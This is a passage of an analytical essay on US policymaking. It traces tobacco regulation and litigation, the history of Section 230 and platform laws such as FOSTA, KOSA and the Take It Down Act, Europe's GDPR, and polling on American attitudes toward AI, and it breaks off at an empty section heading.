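Mowery and colleagues tried to measure the harm done by state laws that preempt local smoking rules. At the end of 2001, 18 states had such laws covering government workplaces, private workplaces or restaurants. These states averaged 35 local ordinances each, compared with 81 in other states, but the numbers varied so much from state to state that the difference could have been due to chance. Fewer of their indoor workers had smoke-free workplaces, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. Smokers in these states were significantly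 less likely to support smoke-free rules.

The causation in that last result could run in either direction, since a state with many contented smokers is more likely to pass a preemption law. Mowery and colleagues think local debates themselves change minds, and they cite studies showing that support rises after a smoke-free law takes effect, especially among smokers. The thermostatic model predicts the opposite. People who have eaten in a smoke-free restaurant know that the law didn't close it, and they may have enjoyed eating there. If local debates and laws do build support, a preemption law prevents some of the future demand for regulation as well as the regulation itself.

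Health groups eventually learned to insist on clauses protecting local rules. Delaware repealed its law preempting local smoking rules in 2002, and eight other states had done the same by 2011, when 12 states still had such laws.

### The companies knew

By the early 1990s, only about a quarter of adults smoked, and smokers were having to go outside their office buildings to do it. Manufacturers could still argue that nobody had been forced to start, but that argument depended on people being able to stop. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* quotes an internal Tobacco Institute memo that called addiction "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have", because a company cannot defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted.

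In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies testified under oath to a House subcommittee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Within weeks, newspapers were printing leaked documents from Brown & Williamson, whose lawyer had written in 1963 that nicotine was addictive. The companies now looked like liars, and television could easily replay the footage of the seven executives with their right hands raised.

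Lawsuits then uncovered more documents, since each side in an American case can demand the other's papers. This third image relied on the same health facts as the first warnings but focused on the companies' conduct. That focus suited fraud lawsuits, which the *Cipollone* ruling still allowed.

### The states go to court

Smoking could not cause a single disaster that would advance tobacco control as thalidomide had advanced drug regulation, because smokers die one at a time, usually decades after their first cigarette. The scandal over the documents came closer to a focusing event, and lawyers were best placed to use it.

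For years, juries had sided with tobacco companies against individual smokers. Then, in 1994, Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the companies for the state's cost of treating sick smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poor people. According to Derthick's *Federalism and the Politics of Tobacco* (2001), a private lawyer had approached Moore about suing, and private firms financed the case in return for a share of any winnings, so Moore needed no money from the legislature. The governor went to court to stop the suit and lost.

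Moore's partner in the case, the private lawyer Richard Scruggs, had paid for a poll in four counties, which found that a jury would not back the state, even after the pollster removed everyone who was hostile to lawsuits in general. In a clear case of venue shopping, he and Moore therefore filed in a chancery court, where a judge decides without a jury. The judge ruled that the companies could not argue that the state had gained from tobacco taxes or from smokers' early deaths.

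Florida went further. In April 1994 a plaintiffs' lawyer drafted an amendment so that, when the state sued to recover Medicaid costs, defendants could no longer argue that smokers had accepted the risk. Legislators attached it to an obscure bill in the last week of the session and passed it without debate. By the end of May 1997, 31 states had followed Mississippi in suing the tobacco companies. The companies settled with Mississippi that July for $3.6 billion and with Florida in August for $11.3 billion.

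The lawyers said the public wanted this, but Derthick shows that polls contradicted them. In five polls from 1997, between 64 and 76 percent of respondents said smokers themselves were mainly to blame for their illnesses. In another poll, just after the Mississippi settlement, more than half said companies should not have to refund states for treating poor smokers. Derthick disapproves of making policy through lawsuits and so had a motive to stress these figures. In April 1997, however, 72 percent supported a proposed tax increase of 43 cents a packet to help insure children. Americans apparently liked particular restrictions, especially to protect children, but did not want to punish the companies.

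### How the McCain bill died

On 20 June 1997 the tobacco companies and the state attorneys general agreed on a national deal. The companies would pay about $368 billion over 25 years, limit their advertising and accept regulation by the FDA. A senator calculated in the Congressional Record (1998) that the payments would have raised the price of cigarettes by about 62 cents a packet. In exchange, the companies would get immunity from most lawsuits. Only Congress could grant that immunity, so the deal needed a law.

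President Clinton took months to respond and never endorsed it. Meanwhile, documents from a Minnesota lawsuit embarrassed the companies further and encouraged their critics to ask for more. Clinton proposed spending the tobacco money on domestic programmes, which annoyed Republicans. Early in 1998 Trent Lott, the Republican Senate majority leader, asked John McCain to produce a bill in the Commerce Committee. According to Time's *Up in Smoke*, Lott didn't much want a bill but feared that Democrats would punish his party in the November elections for blocking one.

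McCain's committee approved the bill by 19 votes to 1. It was much tougher than the previous summer's deal, partly because McCain had revised it to satisfy critics led by the former Surgeon General C. Everett Koop and the former FDA commissioner David Kessler. The companies would pay at least $516 billion and face penalties if teenage smoking didn't fall, and the price of a packet would rise by $1.10 over five years. Instead of immunity, the companies got a cap of $8 billion a year on what they might have to pay in lawsuits.

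In April the companies abandoned the negotiations and started advertising against the bill. Time and Clinton put the cost of the campaign at $40 million, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Defeat of Tobacco Bill* put it at $50 million. McCain told the Senate he had heard $100 million, according to the Congressional Record. The insurance industry's famous advertisements against Clinton's health plan had cost about $10 million. The tobacco advertisements described the bill as a huge tax increase to pay for big government and hardly mentioned health.

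The argument was clever and partly true, because smokers would have paid. In Wilson's scheme, the companies recast the bill's costs as falling on 46 million smokers, many of them on modest incomes, rather than on a few hated firms. McCain complained that callers to talk shows were parroting the advertisements.

The Senate debated the bill for about 80 hours over four weeks. Republicans added a tax cut for married couples and money to fight illegal drugs, and Lott told the bill's supporters that this would help it pass. Other senators removed the cap on the companies' liability and limited lawyers' fees. On 9 June conservatives handed out a poll at the Republican senators' weekly lunch showing voters against the bill by 57 to 34 percent. The poll's wording was slanted, and the tobacco industry had paid for part of it. Mitch McConnell, from tobacco-growing Kentucky, told Lott that the party's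 candidates were now safe and that the companies had promised to run advertisements defending senators who voted no.

On 17 June Lott told McCain that he was pulling the bill. A motion to end debate failed with 57 votes to 42, three short of the 60 needed. Only two Democrats, from Kentucky and Virginia, voted no. A motion to waive a budget rule that the bill broke then failed, 53 to 46, which sent the bill back to committee. California Healthline's *Tobacco* quotes Republicans who objected to the bill's cost, and Democrats who replied that Republicans had loaded it with expensive amendments.

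The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Strong Link Shown Between Senate…* reports that senators who consistently opposed the bill had taken far more tobacco money than its supporters. Companies also give money to politicians who already agree with them, so this doesn't show that the donations decided the vote. Low salience probably mattered as much. Polls that spring found 38 percent of Americans saying the government was doing too little to regulate tobacco, and 59 percent saying it was doing enough or too much. Moore blamed "overreaching" on all sides, which is also plausible, since the tougher terms turned the companies from reluctant partners into opponents with a large advertising budget.

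### The settlement

Lawyers for the states and the companies went back to private talks. In November 1998 the 46 states that had not settled separately signed the Master Settlement Agreement, in which the companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and stop advertising on billboards and public transport. The companies paid less and accepted fewer restrictions than under the 1997 deal, but got less protection from future lawsuits. The FDA got no new powers, because only Congress could grant them.

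Six of the states that signed had never sued. Derthick's explanation is that manufacturers would raise prices everywhere to pay for the settlements, so smokers in a state that stayed out would help fund payments to other states. Many attorneys general also had weak cases, and judges had just dismissed the ones in Indiana and Idaho.

*Taking on tobacco* (Spill, Licari and Ray, 2001) examined what set off this rush to court using event history analysis, a method for estimating what makes a state more likely to act at a given time. It concluded that crises and events had clearly mobilised the attorneys general, who were acting as policy entrepreneurs with partisan motives. The first settlements do resemble focusing events, being sudden and very visible. But they showed that the companies would pay, whereas Birkland's definition requires a harm. Officials could notice a sum like $3.6 billion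 without any public anger.

The settlement money did little for tobacco control directly. In 2001 the states spent about 9 percent of it on preventing smoking, and Illinois put 72 percent of its share into property-tax relief. *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* (Jayawardhana, Bradford and colleagues, 2014) found that states that received more per person had, if anything, weaker controls. *Tobacco Control Strategies* (Rabin, 2015) ranks litigation and advertising limits below public information, clean-air rules and taxes. That ranking may slightly understate the effect of the lawsuits, because the price rise they caused worked like a tax.

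### The FDA loses, then wins

The FDA had meanwhile tried to act alone. With Clinton's approval, it claimed authority over cigarettes in 1995, arguing that nicotine is a drug, and in 1996 it issued rules against marketing to children. The companies sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled against the agency 5 to 4. The majority reasoned that the FDA would ordinarily have to ban so dangerous a product, but every tobacco law Congress had passed since 1965 assumed that cigarettes would stay on sale, so the mild 1965 labelling act was still protecting the industry 35 years later. In a poll a few months before the ruling, 69 percent of Americans had agreed that the FDA should regulate tobacco companies.

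Philip Morris, the largest manufacturer, had by then begun to move toward supporting regulation. In 1996 it started Project Sunrise, an 11-year plan to restore its reputation as a responsible company. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration* quotes an internal presentation from 1999 that called it "desirable to work with regulators", while the industry was still fighting the FDA in court. According to Glantz and colleagues, the company stood to gain because limits on marketing tend to preserve existing market shares, which suits the market leader. They add that government oversight could shift some responsibility for warning smokers from the manufacturer to the state, and that "regulated by the FDA" sounds reassuring.

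Health groups negotiated a bill with Philip Morris, and Congress passed it on 12 June 2009 as the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. It let the FDA set standards for tobacco products, restrict their marketing and order companies to reduce nicotine, though not to zero. The FDA could not ban cigarettes, and the act banned flavourings but exempted menthol. The act gave states and towns back the power over advertising that they had lost in 1965, but barred them from setting their own product standards.

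Glantz and colleagues think the health groups settled for too little. The groups had agreed to the main terms years earlier, when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power. By 2009 Democrats held the presidency and both chambers, and three weeks before the final vote an appeals court had unanimously upheld a ruling that the companies had broken the federal racketeering law by deceiving the public. Glantz and colleagues may well be right that a tougher bill could have passed, but people who had watched the McCain bill fail after it was made tougher had reason to accept the bill on offer.

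The act also required picture warnings covering half of the front and back of each packet. The companies argued that the warnings violated their freedom of speech, and an appeals court struck down the first set in 2012. According to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*, the FDA issued another set in 2020, and the companies won their latest postponement in December 2022.

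## Why did internet law change so little when opinion of the platforms soured?

In 2015, 71 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that technology companies had a positive effect on the country. By 2019 the figure was 50 percent, and the share who saw a negative effect had almost doubled, to 33 percent. Yet the federal law that most affects what platforms can be sued for, Section 230, dates from 1996, when Congress passed it during a scare over online pornography.

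### The cyberporn scare

In 1995, when about one in seven American adults was online, Senator James Exon of Nebraska filled a blue binder with pornography printed from the internet and invited colleagues to look through it. His Communications Decency Act made it a crime to send "indecent" material to minors online, or to display "patently offensive" material where they could see it. That June, the Senate voted 84 to 16 to add it to a telecommunications bill.

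About two weeks later, *Time* put the word "Cyberporn" on its cover, above a horrified child. The story relied on a study by Marty Rimm, an undergraduate, who reported that 83.5 percent of the pictures in certain Usenet discussion groups were pornographic. According to the same article, pornographic picture files made up about 3 percent of Usenet messages, and Usenet carried 11.5 percent of internet traffic. Together, these figures suggest that pornography made up about a third of one percent of internet traffic. Within weeks, other researchers found serious flaws in the study. The Senate had voted before the cover appeared, but the cover probably made the indecency rules harder to drop.

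Two members of the House, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, worried instead that an online service took a bigger legal risk by trying to remove filth than by ignoring it. A New York court had just ruled that one such service, Prodigy, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it screened what users wrote. An earlier court had excused a rival that didn't screen. The House adopted the Cox-Wyden amendment by 420 to 4, and negotiators put it into the same act as Exon's rules.

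Their amendment became Section 230, which bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Someone defamed in a post can therefore sue the user who wrote it but usually not the platform. A platform can also remove material in good faith without becoming liable for what it leaves up.

In *Reno v. ACLU*, decided in June 1997, the Supreme Court struck down the main indecency provisions of the Communications Decency Act. The Court reasoned that Congress could not limit adults to speech fit for children, and it declined to give Congress the extra freedom it has to regulate broadcasting. Section 230 of the Act survived because nobody had challenged it. That November an appeals court held that Section 230 protected even a platform that knew about a defamatory post and was slow to take it down.

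A campaign to hold companies responsible for what children saw online thus ended with a law that shields them from liability. Exon had wanted the opposite, but Cox and Wyden got part of what they wanted, since the large platforms do remove a great deal of material.

### The day Wikipedia went dark

Platforms had a good image for the next fifteen years, and in 2012 they used it to fight two copyright bills. Film studios and record companies wanted help against foreign websites that offered pirated copies. The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate would have let courts order search engines to drop such sites and payment companies to cut them off. Early versions would also have made internet providers block them. PIPA left its Senate committee without an opposing vote. The bill looked like client politics in Wilson's sense, a benefit for one industry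 that few others would notice.

Opponents drew public attention to the bills. On 18 January 2012 the English Wikipedia replaced its articles with a protest page for a day. Google covered its logo with a black bar and collected more than seven million signatures. The news organisation ProPublica counted a rise in declared opponents in Congress from 31 to 101 overnight, while declared supporters fell from 80 to 65. Two days after the blackout the leaders of both chambers postponed the bills, and Congress never revived them.

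The protest fits Schattschneider's account of conflict, since the losing side in a private dispute won by bringing in the public. But it doesn't show that the public can get whatever law it wants, because the protesters wanted Congress to do nothing, which is the easiest thing to get from it. They also had help from companies that could reach most American internet users through their own front pages, and no campaign to regulate platforms has had such help.

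### Cambridge Analytica and the California deadline

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained data on Facebook users without their knowledge. Facebook had known about this since 2015. About 270,000 people had installed a personality quiz app, and Facebook's rules at the time let the app collect information about their friends too. Facebook estimated that the data covered up to 87 million people.

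This has most of the features of a focusing event, although nobody could point to a particular injury. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, answered questions in Congress over two days in April, but Congress did not pass a privacy law afterward.

California passed a privacy law in June 2018, about three months after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had spent about $3 million of his own money to put a privacy measure on the November ballot and had collected more than 600,000 signatures. He offered to withdraw it if the legislature passed a similar law by 28 June, the deadline for withdrawing ballot measures. Legislators rewrote a dormant bill, both chambers approved it unanimously, and the governor signed it that day.

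Companies disliked the bill but disliked the ballot measure more, because it would have given consumers wide rights to sue and been very hard for legislators to amend. Facebook had stopped funding the campaign against the measure in April, presumably because publicly opposing privacy rules would have looked bad at the time. In 2020 Mactaggart went back to the voters, who approved stricter rules and a state agency to enforce them.

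Scandal mattered in California, but the state also had a finished text, a backer, Mactaggart, who was willing to pay for it, and a date after which legislators would no longer control the decision. Congress had none of these in 2018, and nobody can threaten it with a national referendum because the United States doesn't hold them.

### What FOSTA did

Congress did narrow Section 230 that same spring. Backpage, a classified ads website, had carried many ads for sex, some of them for trafficked children, and had used Section 230 to defeat lawsuits by victims. The Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA, removed Section 230's protection for certain trafficking claims and made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution. It passed the House by 388 to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2. Facebook supported the bill, and with thousands of moderators it could manage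 the new legal risk more easily than a small website could.

The evidence on the act's effects is discouraging. The FBI used older laws to seize Backpage, the site that inspired the act, five days before President Trump signed it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2021 that prosecutors had used the new offence once. It also found that the market had dispersed to sites hosted abroad, where evidence was harder to get. Craigslist stopped running personal advertisements.

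Sex workers say FOSTA made them less safe, because they had used websites to screen clients. In a 2020 survey by Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf for a sex workers' advocacy group, about a third of 98 respondents reported more violence from clients. The respondents chose to take part, and the group opposed the law, so the figure may not be typical. Still, nobody has produced good evidence that FOSTA reduced trafficking.

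### Frances Haugen and the Kids Online Safety Act

In the autumn of 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave the *Wall Street Journal* and Congress thousands of internal documents. One slide reported that 32 percent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Senators compared Facebook to the cigarette makers, and the comparison was reasonable in one respect, because both were damaged by evidence that they had studied the harm and kept quiet. Lawsuits had forced out most of the tobacco papers, but Section 230 usually ended lawsuits against platforms before the exchange of documents began, so the public needed a leaker to see Facebook's research.

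Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, a Democrat and a Republican who had led the hearing, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) a few months later. Its central "duty of care" would require platforms to take reasonable steps in their design to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders, depression and anxiety. After several rewrites, the Senate passed it 91 to 3 on 30 July 2024.

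House Republican leaders then refused to take up the bill. Axios' *House leadership punts kids online safety to next year* (2024) quotes a leadership aide who called its goal "noble" but its solutions "very problematic" because of their likely effect on free speech. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Now Is the Time for Congress* (2024) blames lobbying by Meta and Alphabet, the parent companies of Facebook and Google. Both explanations are probably true. The lobbying would have achieved less if members had not already objected on principle.

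In the next Congress, Republicans on the House commerce committee combined twelve bills into the KIDS Act, which replaced the duty of care with a requirement for "reasonable policies" against a shorter list of harms, including sexual exploitation and the sale of drugs. The committee approved it in March 2026 on a party-line vote. The committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, then struck a deal that let states keep stricter laws (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). On 29 June the House passed the bill by 267 to 117, eleven votes more than the two-thirds of those voting that the procedure required.

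Blumenthal had already called the revised text "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own version of KOSA (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Each chamber then had a bill with wide support in both parties, but the bills differed on the main point. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in January 2027 has to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but their 56 to 44 Senate majority will be four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

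### Why the narrow laws pass

Congress has not been idle about the internet. What it has passed is mostly about children or sex.

| Measure | What it restricts | In Congress | In court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Decency Act, indecency rules (1996) | Indecent speech that minors might see | Passed | Struck down in 1997 |
| Child Online Protection Act (1998) | Commercial websites' display of material harmful to minors | Passed | Blocked; never took effect |
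| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (1998) | Collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent | Passed | In force since 2000 |
| SOPA and PIPA (2012) | Access to foreign piracy sites | Withdrawn before a vote | |
| FOSTA (2018) | Promoting prostitution and trafficking | Passed | Upheld on appeal in 2023 |
| General privacy bills (2022 and 2024) | Collecting anyone's data | No vote in either chamber | |
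| Kids Online Safety Act (2024) | Design that harms minors | Passed the Senate only | |
| Take It Down Act (2025) | Sexual images published without consent | Passed | |

The Take It Down Act passed under the most favourable conditions. It makes it a crime to publish sexual images of someone without consent, including images made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. One of the people behind it was Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nude pictures of her. Snapchat took about nine months to remove them, and acted only after Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. The Senate passed the bill without a recorded vote, the House passed it by 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. Large platforms endorsed it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that the deadline would lead platforms to delete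 lawful posts without checking, but this argument was hard to make in response to a story like Berry's.

A sympathetic victim isn't enough to pass a bill, though. Parents whose children had died campaigned for KOSA for years. The difference seems to be how precisely a bill defines the harm. A nude picture that its subject never agreed to is easy to recognise, but a post that worsens a teenager's depression is much harder to define, and it may be lawful and help another teenager. The indecency rules of 1996 had the same defect, and the courts struck them down after Congress passed them.

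Narrow bills also cost large companies little. SOPA was narrow too, but it put the cost on platforms and seemed to threaten ordinary users, and it failed.

### Four explanations for the rest

**The parties see opposite problems.** Many Democrats think platforms leave up too much, such as hate speech and false claims about vaccines, while many Republicans think they take down too much, especially from conservatives. Trump and Joe Biden both called for repealing Section 230 in 2020, for nearly opposite reasons. In 2021 Texas and Florida passed laws to stop large platforms from removing political speech, while other states were pressing platforms to remove more.

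Disagreement between the parties explains very well why Congress didn't rewrite Section 230, and it explains part of the trouble with the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). Some on the left feared that conservative officials would use the bill's duty of care against information for gay and transgender teenagers, and some on the right feared that a Democratic administration would use it against anti-abortion views. People are less willing to support a vague duty when they don't trust whoever will enforce it. But disagreement doesn't explain the failure on privacy, where the parties largely agree. A general privacy bill left its House committee in July 2022 by 53 votes to 2.

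**The First Amendment is an obstacle.** Courts have struck down or blocked many laws on online speech, and IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that KOSA resembles a California design code for children's services that a federal judge blocked. However, constitutional doubt didn't stop Congress from legislating in 1996, and it doesn't stop the states now. It gives opponents a respectable argument and determines which laws last, but it has less influence on which ones pass. It hardly applies to a rule on the sale of location data.

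The obstacle is also lower than it was. In June 2025 the Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 to uphold a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. More than twenty states had similar laws by then. Judges have blocked some state age limits for social media and let others take effect while lawsuits continued.

**The US has no federal regulator dedicated to the internet.** The closest is the FTC, which also polices cigarette advertisements and funeral homes. It generally can't fine a company for a first unfair practice. It could make Facebook pay $5 billion in 2019, after Cambridge Analytica, because the company had broken a 2012 settlement, and Facebook's share price rose when the amount was reported.

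A website, unlike a nuclear plant, needs no licence, so its critics have no licensing proceeding to join. The children's privacy law of 1998 also supports the explanation that internet law changed little because the platforms had no regulator. It gave the FTC power to write rules, which the agency has since tightened twice without a new act of Congress. But the regulator is missing because Congress failed to legislate, so its absence explains why little happened between scandals better than why the scandals didn't lead Congress to create a regulator.

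**Preemption splits supporters of a federal privacy law.** Companies want one national law in place of many state ones, but California's representatives don't want to lose their state's. The 2022 bill would have overridden most state privacy laws, and Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker and a Californian, declined to bring it to a vote. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee, thought the bill's enforcement was too weak. A second attempt collapsed in 2024 when House Republican leaders objected. In June 2026 the White House offered to accept KOSA and federal age checks in return for a block on state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*.

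I think the main obstacle was preemption for privacy law and the division between the parties for speech law. Neither fully explains what happened to KOSA, because Guthrie and Pallone settled the preemption dispute and the Senate still wouldn't accept their bill. The remaining disagreement was about how much to require of the companies, and money and lobbying probably did affect that.

### How Europe got a privacy law

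The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their personal data, requires organisations to have a legal basis for using it, and allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission proposed it in January 2012, and it took effect on 25 May 2018. Many Americans mistook it for a response to the Cambridge Analytica story, which had appeared two months before it took effect.

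Lobbying over the EU's General Data Protection Regulation was so heavy that members of the European Parliament tabled nearly 4,000 amendments, and by early 2013 the proposal was at risk of becoming much weaker. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency collected data from American internet companies. In March 2014 Parliament backed a strong text by 621 votes to 10. The political scientists Nikhil Kalyanpur and Abraham Newman argue that the revelations turned the American companies' lobbying into a liability. As with thalidomide, the scandal broke when a draft law already existed.

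The EU also lacked two of the American obstacles. Every member country already had a national data protection authority, whose officials had an interest in a stronger law. Preemption was not an obstacle either, because the regulation gave business the single set of rules it wanted while being at least as strict as most of the national laws it replaced. An American bill could offer business uniform rules only by weakening the law in California. Europeans also have an explicit right to data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, whereas American companies can sometimes invoke the Constitution against privacy rules.

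The GDPR has had problems as well as successes. Most of the large American platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator handles the biggest cases. It was slow to begin fining the platforms, though it fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023. A study by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that new apps arrived at half the previous rate. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening some of the law's requirements.

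### Juries and attorneys general

American critics of the platforms eventually went to court, as states had done against the tobacco companies. Plaintiffs argued that the platform companies had designed addictive products, with features such as endless scrolling, and had misled the public about the danger. They made these arguments, rather than complaining about particular posts as before, to avoid Section 230.

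On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood. Another verdict against Meta had come a day earlier in New Mexico (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The damages in Los Angeles were $6 million, trivial for either company, but thousands of similar claims were pending. The trial judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict, and Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported in July that Meta had appealed.

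Four state attorneys general took Meta to trial in Oakland in August. Within ten days Meta had settled with 52 attorneys general without admitting wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). According to MLex (2026), Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, plus another $5 billion if rival companies adopt the same safety features. Users under 18 would have a default limit of two hours a day that only a parent could change, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m.

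These terms are more specific than anything in KOSA, and the states obtained them without a vote in Congress. They may also avoid some of the constitutional problems, because a company can agree to limits that the government might not be allowed to impose. The tobacco companies had accepted a billboard ban in the same way.

The settlement also has drawbacks familiar from tobacco, since it needed a court's approval and binds only one company. Shahid (2026), in *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*, rejects the comparison with cigarettes, arguing that Meta's algorithms exploit users' data and keep changing. The objection is fair, because cigarettes changed little between 1998 and 2008, while a list of banned features can go out of date in a year. Nor did the settlement end Meta's legal troubles. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports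 that another New Mexico jury found in September that the company had wilfully lied 26 times. Some of the lies concerned its promised investigation of other app developers after Cambridge Analytica, eight years earlier.

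## How has the image of AI changed, and how much do voters care?

Public opinion soured on AI in less than a year, compared with about four years for the internet platforms. In December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 38 percent of American adults told Pew that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. By August 2023 the figure was 52 percent, and it has barely moved since. But the issue has low salience, since hardly anyone names AI when pollsters ask about the country's most important problem.

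### One jump and a plateau

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the whole series, in percentages of US adults:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45 | 46 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 37 |
| More excited than concerned | 18 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

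The share of people excited about AI was never large. It fell by five points between 2022 and 2023, while the share with mixed feelings fell by ten.

Overall concern has plateaued since 2023 partly because opposite changes in two age groups offset each other. Concern rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026 among adults under 30, but fell from 59 to 47 percent among people aged 50 to 64. It hardly changed in the other age groups.

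Younger adults are also the most likely to use AI, so using it doesn't seem to have reassured them. The share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in February 2026 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). In a survey from the same period, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), 34 percent of heavy users viewed AI negatively, compared with 47 percent of light users. But only 23 percent of heavy users viewed it positively, and people who like AI presumably use it more in the first place.

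Pew's question may also miss increases in how concerned people are. It asks about daily life and offers three answers, so someone who was uneasy about chatbots in 2023 and feared a catastrophe in 2026 would have given the same answer both times.

Polls on the pace of AI show a similar pattern. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly. YouGov (2026) found 71 percent in early May, and the AP-NORC Center found 64 percent in late September (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). By then the heads of the leading AI companies had themselves called for a slowdown. The polls are only roughly comparable, because Pew's offered a "not sure" option that 16 percent chose, but they give no sign that the executives' warnings changed many minds.

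### What the parties agree on

Majorities of both parties think AI is moving too fast. In a YouGov poll that ended on 1 June 2026, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said so. The gap was much wider in the AP-NORC poll, with 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Republicans may have followed President Trump, who had publicly opposed slowing down because he feared China would gain, but two polls from different pollsters aren't enough to establish a trend.

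The parties agree more about what government should do. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that most Democrats and most Republicans share both priorities. Republicans care more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats care more about the environment.

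Trust is another matter. In Pew's February survey 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly. On both questions, distrust has fallen among Republicans and risen among Democrats since 2024:

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
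|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| Companies to develop AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

The change in the first row probably has less to do with AI than with the presidency passing from Joe Biden to Donald Trump between the two surveys. The second row is more worrying for anyone who wants a bipartisan law, because the parties barely differed on companies in 2024 and are now 12 points apart.

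Neither party has won the public over on AI. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, asked Americans which party they agreed with on twelve policy areas. On AI, 22 percent chose the Democrats, 23 percent the Republicans and 51 percent neither. The next highest figure for "neither" was 33 percent, on the budget deficit. In other September 2026 polls, AP-NORC gave the Democrats a tiny lead on AI, while New York Times/Siena gave the Republicans a small one, which Rothschild (2026) covered in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*.

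Voters disagree about who should oversee AI. In a Fox News poll, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. By this measure, state legislators have about as much public support for acting as members of Congress do.

### Other countries worry less

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 34 percent of people in the median country and 16 percent in South Korea. A median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, and 37 percent trusted the United States.

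The country with one of the most worried publics has passed no comprehensive AI law, while the European Union, which includes less worried countries, has passed the AI Act. This fits the finding that institutions matter at least as much as opinion. Regulation may also reduce worry by making people feel that someone is overseeing AI. In a British survey published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72 percent said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent two years earlier.

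### What the press wrote

Studies of news coverage suggest why opinion jumped when it did. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined how AI was portrayed in more than 49,000 sentences from 5,846 articles. The articles appeared on widely read English-language news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. Coverage rose tenfold after the release, and articles quoted experts and political leaders more, linked AI more closely with danger, and described it in more human terms.

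Xian and colleagues (2024) reached a milder conclusion in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*. They used software to sort 24,827 articles from 2018 to November 2023 by topic and tone, and found mostly neutral to positive coverage. Business stories were the most positive, while stories about regulation and security were neutral to negative.

These findings are compatible because a newspaper can run a dozen cheerful articles about companies adopting AI and one alarming article about extinction, and readers may remember only the alarming one. The amount of coverage and its frightening content rose in the same months as Pew's measure of concern, as the theory of attribute agenda setting would predict. But millions of people also tried ChatGPT in those months, and neither study can separate the effect of news coverage from that of direct experience. Both studies end in 2023, so they can't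 explain why concern stopped rising overall but kept rising among the young.

### Several hostile images at once

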